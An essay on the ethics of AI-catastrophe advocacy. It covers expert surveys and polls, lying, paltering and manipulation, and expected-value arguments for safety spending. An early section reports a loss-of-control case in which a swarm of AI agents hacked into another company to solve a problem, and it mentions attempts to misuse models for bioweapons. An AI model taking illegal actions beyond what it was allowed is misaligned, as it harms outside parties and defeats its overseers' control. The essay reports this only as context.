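# Sincere and strategic use of catastrophic-risk arguments in AI safety advocacy

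## Who warns of AI catastrophe, and how far their audiences disagree

A catastrophic-risk argument holds that AI development should be regulated, slowed or stopped because AI might cause harm on the scale of mass death or worse. An advocate is anyone who argues for such measures, publicly or privately, including campaigners, researchers, companies, officials and donors. Advocates often have to persuade people who think a catastrophe is far less likely than they do. Some give the reasons that convinced them, while others look for whatever reasons will convince the listener. Critics suspect a few advocates, above all AI companies, of not believing their own warnings. The dispute intensified in September 2026, after researchers at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, said publicly that the technology might kill everyone within about a decade.

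### Catastrophe and credence

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A plague that killed a tenth of the world's people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild. Advocates mostly describe two routes to either outcome. One is misuse, in which people use AI to build weapons. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and notes that Anthropic and Google have both disclosed attempts to use their models for biological weapons. The other is loss of control, in which an AI system is given a goal and takes dangerous or illegal steps that nobody asked for to achieve it. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains this route with the example of a swarm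 of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. Nobody died, but advocates fear that a much more capable system with more responsibility would act similarly where the stakes are higher.

Definitions of "catastrophe" vary. A survey of 272 experts by MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative defined it as more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 categories of risk more than 10% likely to cause such a catastrophe by 2030. This is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance of mass death, because a severe cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anybody.

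A credence is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage. A traveller who sets off late and thinks she has a one in five chance of missing her train has a credence of 0.2 that she will miss it. Her companion, looking at the same clock, may have a credence of 0.05, and both may be sincere. Researchers often call a credence about AI catastrophe "p(doom)". The traveller can base her estimate on trains she has caught before, but nobody has a record of earlier encounters with superhuman machines on which to base a p(doom).

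### The people who warn

Mainstream advocacy on AI catastrophe starts from a one-sentence statement in 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which called on the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV, the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind. The statement contains no probability, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy. This presumably made it easy to sign, since someone who put the risk at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both accept every word. It also left the signatories to explain their positions afterwards, and their explanations differ a good deal.

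Some of the starkest warnings come from the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes as coordinating to slow AI progress.

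Campaigners outside the companies tend to be less willing to put a percentage on the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, declines to give one. He and Nate Soares argue in their book that if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods, "everyone dies", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises it. David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, describes a slower process. As AI automates more of the economy, he told the Los Angeles Times, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

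The best-known academic warning of AI catastrophe is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. He told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Legislators' advisers are often academics. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton, chairs the International AI Safety Report. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that "It is not acceptable to deploy dangerous models that can be used against us", and objected equally to models that might escape human control. His remarks, as quoted by International Business Times, give no probability and do not mention extinction. Elsewhere he has compared the current path to playing Russian roulette with humanity.

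Some of the people who warn of catastrophe used to work at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded a nonprofit to warn about AI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, according to Alexander. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

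Advocates' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from roughly one in ten to near certainty, and some do not specify a period. Leading researchers also disagree about the danger. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs an AI company and says he is not worried.

### What AI researchers answer

Individual warnings show what the most alarmed people think. For the wider field, the main evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. The latest round began in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question concerned the probability that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is existential risk as defined above, which includes outcomes in which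 people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so an answer of 10% is not a 10% forecast of everybody's death. The wording of the 2023 round, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes in full, set no deadline, whereas Hinton and Hubinger were speaking of a single decade.

The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts asked the question in three versions. Across all three, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The median in the 2023 round was 5%.

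A campaigner can therefore truthfully say that half of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe, while an opponent can truthfully say that nearly half put the chance lower. The spread seems to matter more than the midpoint. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and at least another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That goes a little far, since even a 1% chance of catastrophe is a striking risk to attribute to one's own profession, but the experts do not offer a single number for outsiders to defer to.

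The survey's sample may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers with strong views may have been more likely to reply, but it is hard to say which way that would bias the result. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at those venues. It also warns that even experts may be poor judges of a risk without precedent. The data were more than 18 months old when published and predate the incidents and resignations of 2026.

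Some objections concern the survey question itself. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 round. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that the survey dwelt on "baseless speculation" without naming a mechanism, and that vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that learning whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern is worth at least one survey. Van Erven's point about mechanism is fair, because two people who both answer 10% may have quite different events in mind and therefore want different laws.

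Open-ended questions also give a different picture. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers that Portfolio cites, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked this way. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of hand-coded answers of this kind, quite possibly the same ones, and reports worries "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction would suggest. Researchers can think extinction unlikely but worth guarding against, and still worry more about other problems. Similarly, 83% of AI Impacts respondents called the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Some 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but they split evenly on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress than today's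 and 34% slower.

Estimates from smaller samples vary even more. IDM cites a figure of about 3% for the chance that AI wipes out humanity this century, from an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others thought the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and some refused to give an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among audience members polled before an event on the subject at Harvard. The paper acknowledges that people who attend such an event are not typical. An advocate who mostly speaks to such audiences could easily misjudge how a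 legislature will receive the same talk.

### What the public answers

The public appears more frightened than the researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the blog SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, after the warnings from Anthropic's staff, Politico published a poll of 2,064 adults in which 63% thought AI could end humanity, according to the Pakistani outlet Express News' *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی ہے* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently on the same poll, describes a milder view, with about two-thirds of respondents warning of "moderate risk".

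Most Americans probably do not put the risk several times higher than the median AI researcher does, although their poll answers imply this if "likely" is taken literally to mean more than 50%. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for a numerical probability of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median about 15%. People who tick "somewhat likely" on a list may give a much smaller figure when asked for a number, so polls that offer such lists are better evidence of unease than of the probability people assign. The unease is widespread. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which only 17% of American adults, compared with 56% of AI experts, expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive.

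How much the public cares about AI risk compared with other issues is less certain. An early poll by Rethink Priorities found it "substantially less of a concern to the public" than nuclear weapons or climate change, though the ordering may have shifted since the summer of 2026. Worry has not kept people away from the technology, and 85% of the chatbot users in the YouGov sample called chatbots at least somewhat helpful. In an AI Policy Institute survey reported by NDTV, 83% of Americans favour regulating or slowing AI development, but respondents give up nothing by saying so. A legislator has to put another bill aside to take up AI, and will want to know whether those 83% would notice that work.

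### Twenty per cent and half a per cent

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, close to the mean in the AI Impacts survey, and gets half an hour with a legislator who puts the chance at 0.5%. The legislator's estimate is low but not eccentric, given how many of the researchers surveyed answered 1% or less.

The legislator would need very strong evidence to reach the advocate's estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences, a person multiplies her starting odds by the ratio of how probable the new evidence would be if the claim were true to how probable it would be if the claim were false. The legislator's odds are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199, and the advocate's are 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Moving from the legislator's odds to the advocate's takes a factor of 199 ÷ 4, or roughly 50. The advocate would need to produce evidence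 about fifty times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not, and the legislator would have to agree that it was. An expert survey with quartiles of 1% and 25% is unlikely to meet that standard, and so is a technical argument the legislator cannot check.

The advocate can state the 20% anyway and explain where it comes from. The legislator then knows what she thinks and can question her about it, but he may decide that she is a crank and discount whatever else she says.

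An advocate can also leave out her own estimate of the risk and argue from her listener's, saying that even a 1 in 200 chance of losing everything justifies some safeguards. He can follow that argument without conceding much. But unless she tells him otherwise, he may come away thinking she considers the danger as remote as he does.

Or she can talk about another subject on which he may already want to act, such as jobs, children's safety or engineered pathogens, and use message tests to learn which works best. He might then vote as she hopes without learning why she asked for the meeting.

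## What makes an argument sincere

If the advocate spent her half-hour talking about jobs while thinking about extinction, many people would call her insincere, but they might mean different things, and she cannot answer them until they say which. One critic may suspect that she does not believe her own figures on job losses. Another may accept that she believes them but object that she would never have asked for the meeting just to discuss them.

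### Five questions

People who ask whether an argument is sincere may be asking any of five things:

1. Does the speaker believe the premises?
2. Does she accept the inference, meaning that she thinks the conclusion follows from them?
3. Is this her own reason, a consideration that in fact leads her to hold the view or back the policy?
4. Would she drop the argument if it stopped persuading people?
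5. Does the audience come away with a false belief about any of this?

An advocate may believe an argument's premises but reject its inference. She may accept every figure in a report on AI and unemployment, yet think that unemployment calls for retraining schemes and does not support the limits on AI development she is asking for. Another advocate may accept the whole argument even though it played no part in forming her view. For her it is only a persuasive reason, one she offers because she expects it to move the audience, whether or not it moves her. Many reasons both motivate the advocate and persuade her audience. For example, a researcher who left a laboratory because of a frightening test result may find that the same result frightens senators.

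An instrumental argument is one that a speaker chooses for its effect on the audience and would drop if it stopped working. Sincere speakers can also drop arguments that don't work. A mathematics teacher whose class cannot follow one proof will try another, though she still believes the first. Readiness to switch is more suspicious when the argument was never the speaker's own reason for holding the view, since she then uses it only because it works.

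An argument is sincere if the speaker accepts its premises and inference and does not hide what mainly motivates her. She can still sincerely use a conditional argument, of the form "even if you believe only this", which starts from premises that her audience holds and she may not. The advocate's argument from the legislator's estimate of 1 in 200 is of this kind. It is sincere if she adds that her own estimate is 1 in 5, because she claims only that something follows from his estimate, and he knows that hers is different.

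### Lying and misleading

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul (2021) defines a lie roughly as something false that a person knowingly says in order to deceive. A deliberately misleading statement is true, but the speaker intends it to make the audience believe something false. In her invented example, a speaker lies by saying "I'm an expert on statistics" and misleads by saying "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel".

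The advocate can lie to the legislator or mislead him with a true statement. She lies if she tells him that she too puts the risk at half a per cent. It is true that at least a quarter of the AI researchers surveyed put it at 1% or less, but she misleads him if she tells him this to make him think she shares their view.

Saul's *Lying, Misleading, and What is Said* defines lying more carefully, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Setting aside verbal slips, metaphor, hyperbole and irony, a speaker lies if she says something she believes to be false and takes herself to be in a "warranting context", where she guarantees the truth of what she says. She need not intend to deceive anyone. Saul's example is a frightened witness who denies in court that he saw a murder, although he knows that everyone has seen the CCTV footage of him watching it. He cannot hope to fool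 anybody, but Saul thinks many of us would still call his statement a lie.

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading is any better than lying. Webber (2023) sets out three positions. Saul sees no general moral difference, since both the liar and the misleader use the normal rules of conversation to create a false belief. Clea Rees thinks misleading is usually worse, because the misleader exploits the hearer's trust in both what a speaker asserts and what she implies, while the liar exploits only one of these. Webber thinks lying is usually worse.

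One defence of misleading is that the hearer draws the false conclusion himself and so shares responsibility for it. Saul replies that a mugger is no less guilty when his victim has walked through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds the comparison unsettling, because a misled hearer has to form the false belief, while a mugging victim need not do anything. According to Times Higher Education's *Lying, Misleading, & What is Said*, Saul allows that misleading may be preferable in special settings such as the witness box. This exception seems of little use to an advocate, because a lawyer's job is to question the witness about anything left unsaid, and a legislator in a private meeting usually has nobody to do this for him.

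### How people react to misleading truths

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering in negotiations, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. In the most realistic study, 80 students each played the seller of a plot of land and met a buyer who was secretly working with the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing, and the seller asked which the buyer planned. Some buyers truthfully said commercial development, some lied, and the rest paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before".

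Paltering worked almost as well as lying. On average, sellers who heard the truth would accept no less than $53.6 million, compared with $46.5 million for those who heard the palter and $45.2 million for those who heard the lie. Sellers then learned what the buyers had really planned and rated their honesty on a seven-point scale. Truthful buyers averaged about 6.0, palterers 3.0 and liars 2.3. The gap between palterers and liars was not statistically significant, though a study of 80 people could easily miss a modest difference. Another experiment, with 155 people online, also found no reliable difference in how unethical participants thought the two answers were.

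People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge it less harshly than the people they mislead. When 550 people imagined selling a used car with a history of breakdowns, 71% of those who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could tell an outright lie, even though the lie offered a better chance of a bonus. In another experiment, 98 pairs of strangers negotiated by online chat. Buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they learned the facts, rated it at 2.8. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway. In the last experiment, participants imagined having paltered about a car's engine, and they judged themselves more harshly if the buyer had asked about the engine directly.

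Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has since faced accusations of research fraud. Data Colada, a blog by three researchers, reported evidence of data tampering in four other papers she co-authored, all now retracted. She sued the bloggers and Harvard University. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on the paltering paper say she helped collect data only for a pilot survey of 184 executives, and the fourth says he does not know. Many Co-Authors publishes such answers without checking them. It seems reasonable to set aside that survey, in which 52% admitted to paltering in at least some of their negotiations, and to treat the experiments as ordinary evidence.

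Even so, these experiments are only indirect evidence about advocacy. The experimenters always exposed the deception, whereas a legislator may never discover what an advocate left out. The palterers also hid facts about a deal, while an advocate who palters about herself hides her reasons. The result most likely to carry over is that the two parties judge paltering differently. An advocate who has checked every sentence for accuracy will probably think she behaved well, and may be surprised at how angry the legislator is when he reads her blog.

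### Bullshit and manipulation

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* describes the bullshitter as a speaker who does not care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. An instrumental argument need not be bullshit. If an advocate talks about jobs because the subject does well in message tests, and then spends a week checking the employment data, her argument is instrumental but she plainly cares whether it is true. If she repeats the first alarming figure she finds without checking it, her argument is both instrumental and bullshit.

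Manipulation is harder to define. Philosophers usually distinguish it from both coercion and rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. If manipulation has to bypass reason, an advocate who gives only sound arguments cannot be manipulating anyone.

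Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that a manipulator can use good reasons. He starts from Claudia Mills's description of a manipulator as someone "interested in reasons not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin points out that this does not follow, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better, though not because they are good.

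Gorin's main example is a presidential candidate called Green, who is running solely to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she campaigned mainly on this, so she asks pollsters which policies voters like, adopts them whether or not she supports them, argues for them persuasively and wins. She then pursues emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies really were the right ones. The voters reasoned well from good reasons to a sensible choice, yet Green still seems to have manipulated them. An advocate who cares only about preventing extinction and campaigns on whatever polls well is in much the same position.

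Gorin's conclusion draws only on Green's indifference to the merits of her platform, but Green also conceals why she wants power. Suppose instead that she tells every rally that emissions are her reason for running and that she chose the rest of the platform because voters like it. She is still indifferent, but her supporters know what they are voting for, and it is hard to say whom she has manipulated. Now suppose that she has studied each popular policy and believes in it, but still hides her plans for emissions. Her voters would have nearly the same grievance as in the original example. The manipulation therefore seems to lie mostly in the concealment. The same goes for Gorin's other main example, in which a man gives two months of excellent advice to win enough trust for a lie he intends to tell later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers accordingly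 locate the manipulation in the hidden intent.

Indifference may still be a fault of its own. Klenk argues in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that manipulators are negligent about whether their influence reveals reasons to the other person. On this view, Green did wrong even though her platform happened to be sound, much as a driver who never looks at the road is negligent even if he hits nobody. This suggests also asking whether an advocate would keep using an argument after learning that it was unsound. Many advocates who would drop an argument that stopped persuading people would also drop one that turned out to be false. They choose the most persuasive of the reasons they have already checked, so Gorin's objection to indifference does not apply to them. Gorin also does not think that manipulation is always wrong.

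### Soares's example sentences

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, makes the clearest attempt to apply such distinctions to AI advocacy. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) urges people to say what they actually believe. In a reply to a commenter, he lists three sentences that meet his standard and three that do not. He notes who is speaking beside each sentence that fails, because the same words can be candid or evasive depending on who says them.

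One failure begins "Even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" and goes on to say that the consequences are big enough to deserve attention. Soares's speaker believes the danger is substantial. She has not said that the chance is small, and she may well accept the argument, but it is not her own reason. Her listener will probably underestimate how worried she is. "Even if you think" hints that her own estimate is higher, but not that it is as high as one in five. Another commenter on the post reports that many sceptics online think AI safety advocates rely on a low probability of a very bad outcome, which suggests that audiences draw the wrong conclusion. Adding her own estimate would solve the problem. Someone who thinks the chance is tiny can use the sentence unchanged.

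Another failure occurs when a speaker who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger says everyone can agree it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons. She believes what she says, and bioweapons may even be among her reasons. The only fault is that the listener gets the wrong idea of what worries her most.

The last failing sentence starts "In some unlikely but extreme cases, these companies put civilization at risk", and the speaker again believes the danger is substantial. How bad this is depends on how likely she thinks the danger is. If she puts it at 20%, she can defend "unlikely" as literally true, so the sentence is at worst misleading. If she puts it at 80%, she is lying, because she doesn't believe the danger is unlikely.

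The most surprising example of a sincere statement comes from a speaker who thinks "nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence" but is trying to build it anyway, because he expects to do it better than the next person. He adds that ideally every AI company would shut down. Soares calls the action perhaps a bit cowardly but the statement courageous, provided it is true of the speaker. That seems right about the speaker's sincerity. A listener may think he is a hypocrite or dangerously vain, but still knows what he believes and what he is doing. The same statement is a lie if the speaker would fight any shutdown and says it only to sound reluctant.

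Soares asks for more than sincerity. His test is whether the speaker has plainly named the key issue and said how dire she thinks it is. If a legislator already knows from her published work that she expects extinction, her remark about bioweapons will not mislead him, but she would still fail the test. The test allows for courtesy, so she can tell a senator that he need not agree with her, say what she believes, and then work with him where their interests overlap. Soares also thinks that candour persuades better, but an argument's sincerity does not depend on whether he is right about that.

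### Three harder cases

An employee of an AI company believes that AI may kill everyone and says so in public. She also owns shares in the company, which may rise when investors hear how powerful its models are. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026), which responds to warnings from Anthropic's staff, accepts that the insiders "do believe what they are saying" and describes marketing hype as a by-product. The shares do not make her warning insincere, and if she discloses them, she has not hidden anything. But the money may have influenced how she came to her belief, perhaps without her noticing. She could answer all five questions honestly without revealing that influence, because they concern only what she believes and tells people.

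A spokesperson's position resembles a lawyer's. When a defence lawyer tells a jury that the evidence points to her client's innocence, the jurors do not assume she is giving her own opinion. In Saul's terms, she guarantees particular facts, such as the date on a receipt, but not that she finds her own case convincing. A press officer for a laboratory or a campaign can reasonably claim the same licence as long as the audience knows her job. A scientist who recites lines her employer wrote cannot claim it if her listeners think they are hearing her own judgement. The licence does not cover stating as fact something the speaker knows is untrue.

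The most common case is probably an advocate who has several reasons but mentions only one. She worries about extinction, jobs and the concentration of power, and talks to a trade union about jobs. Offering one reason does not normally imply that there are no others, and a half-hour meeting is too short for all of them. If she would still back the policy with jobs as her only concern, she has given the union a reason that is good enough for her. If jobs alone would never have brought her to the meeting, the union will form a wrong idea of her priorities unless she mentions her other concerns. If a union official asks what worries her most and she answers that jobs matter a great deal to her, when something else worries her more, she is paltering. Participants in the experiment by Rogers and colleagues thought paltering was worse when it was a response to a question.

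The table puts the five questions to these cases and to Gorin's candidate. The answers marked "probably" are guesses about a typical speaker.

| Speaker and argument | Believes the premises | Accepts the inference | Own reason | Would drop it if it stopped working | Audience gets a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the risk large, says "even if the chance is very small" and leaves it there | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | Probably, about her estimate |
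| Says the same and adds her own estimate | Yes | Probably | No | Probably | No |
| Fears superintelligence, mentions only bioweapons | Yes | Yes | In part at most | Probably | Yes, about her main worry |
| Puts the risk at 80%, calls it "unlikely" | No | Probably | No | Probably | Yes, about the risk as she sees it |
| Wants nobody to race, admits to racing, means both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
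| Employee who believes the warning and profits from it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No, if she discloses her stake |
| Spokesperson who privately doubts the warning | Doubtful | Doubtful | No | Yes | No, if the audience knows her role |
| Has several sufficient reasons, gives one | Yes | Yes | Yes | She would switch to another | Usually not, unless someone asks for the main one |
| Gorin's candidate Green | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes, about why she is running |

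### Sincerity, motive and truth

A sincere warning can be false. There is no particular reason to doubt that Kokotajlo, whose estimate is 80%, and LeCun, who is not worried, both mean what they say, but at least one of them must be badly wrong about the danger. Karpf makes a similar point about the Anthropic employees. He thinks they belong to a close-knit community whose members have talked one another into extreme conclusions, and that outsiders should not believe them just because they are sincere. This objection to their judgement would be just as strong if they were all honest. It does not show that they are mistaken, since people can also talk one another into true conclusions.

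A self-interested warning can also be true. A roofer who tells a householder that her roof is about to leak wants the work, but he may be right, and she can have someone else check. With AI catastrophe there is much less to inspect, so people are tempted to judge a warning by the motives of whoever gives it. If a company exaggerated the danger of its models to advertise their power, that would be a good reason to give its warnings less weight, but the models might still be dangerous. A warning might also be true even if the spokesperson giving it privately thinks it is nonsense.

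Good motives do not guarantee sincerity either. Green wants only to cut emissions, yet she misleads most of the people who vote for her. The employee with shares may be entirely candid despite having a financial interest in being heard. Asking an advocate what worries her most, and what she would still support without that worry, is a better test of her sincerity than finding out who pays her.

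## Expected-value arguments for people who think the risk is small

The advocate uses an expected-value argument when she tells the legislator that even a 1 in 200 chance of losing everything justifies some safeguards. Expected value is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a one in ten chance of winning $100 has an expected value of $10, so someone who goes by expected value alone will pay up to $10 for it. By the same reasoning, a legislator can work out how much to spend on preventing a disaster he does not expect to happen.

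### The formula and a worked example

Let p be a person's credence that AI will cause the catastrophe, r the share of that risk that a proposed measure would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if p × r × L is greater than C.

American agencies use the value of a statistical life to compare lives with dollars. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Most agency estimates are close to that figure or a little above it.

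Suppose the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans, and a measure would remove 1% of the risk. At $10 million per life, the loss L is $3,300 trillion. A listener who puts the risk at 0.1% should accept a cost of up to 0.001 × 0.01 × $3,300 trillion, or $33 billion. That is $100 per American, the value of lowering each person's chance of death by 1 in 100,000. An advocate who puts the risk at 10% should accept up to $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per American.

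| Credence in the catastrophe | Most the measure is worth | Backs it at $10 billion | Backs it at $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $3.3 billion | No | No |
| 0.1% | $33 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.5% (the legislator) | $165 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $3.3 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 20% (the advocate) | $6.6 trillion | Yes | Yes |

The $10 billion version is worth its cost to anyone whose credence is above about 0.03%, while the $500 billion version requires a credence of about 1.5%. A legislator who votes for the first because he puts the risk at 0.5% has not committed himself to the second. If the advocate returns a year later with the larger bill, she has to persuade him that p is higher, and he may reasonably remind her that last year she said his figure was enough. In the comments under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares complains that vague talk of "extreme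 risks" lets a speaker "pretend the risks are tiny on Monday and large on Tuesday". An advocate who argues first from the listener's estimate and later from her own is open to the same charge.

The legislator can also reject the conclusion without changing his p. He may think that an American slowdown would only give Chinese companies the lead, in which case r could be zero or negative. He may also think C is much larger than the sum in the bill, because slower AI development could delay cures for diseases. Or he may reject the formula itself, which treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone as equal to the certainty of saving 3,300 people.

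### Shulman and Thornley's case without future generations

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. Many argue that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent an enormous number of good future lives. On this view, L is so large that p × r × L can exceed almost any cost, even when p and r are tiny.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that the argument from the value of future generations "overshoots". A government that followed it would raise taxes and cut social security, medical care and the arts for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it from office. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley therefore calculate what the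 United States should spend if it applies the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for road safety and pollution.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. On that basis, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

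They then propose a package of measures, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The estimate of risk reduction is a judgement. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

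Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit falls to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they find more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

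This is less useful to an AI advocate than it looks. A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is about a twentieth of the risk Shulman and Thornley start from, but a listener who puts the total risk for the decade at 0.1% would have to believe that the package eliminates all of it. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemise. Most of the money goes on pandemic defences, which Shulman and Thornley think would be worth their cost even if they only prevented outbreaks on the scale of COVID-19. Somebody who dismisses the risk of AI catastrophe could therefore accept nearly all of the spending.

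On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion AI portion is worth spending by itself if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.1% for the decade need only believe that the money would remove about 1.5% of that risk. However, this is an argument for funding research on safety and governance, not for slowing AI development, which is what many of the most worried advocates want.

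### Jones's estimate

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He uses this to show that people already make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, not to claim that 4% was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000).

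In his model, a representative person divides her income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of the period. With spending x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person should spend until the last dollar of safety is worth no more to her than a dollar of consumption.

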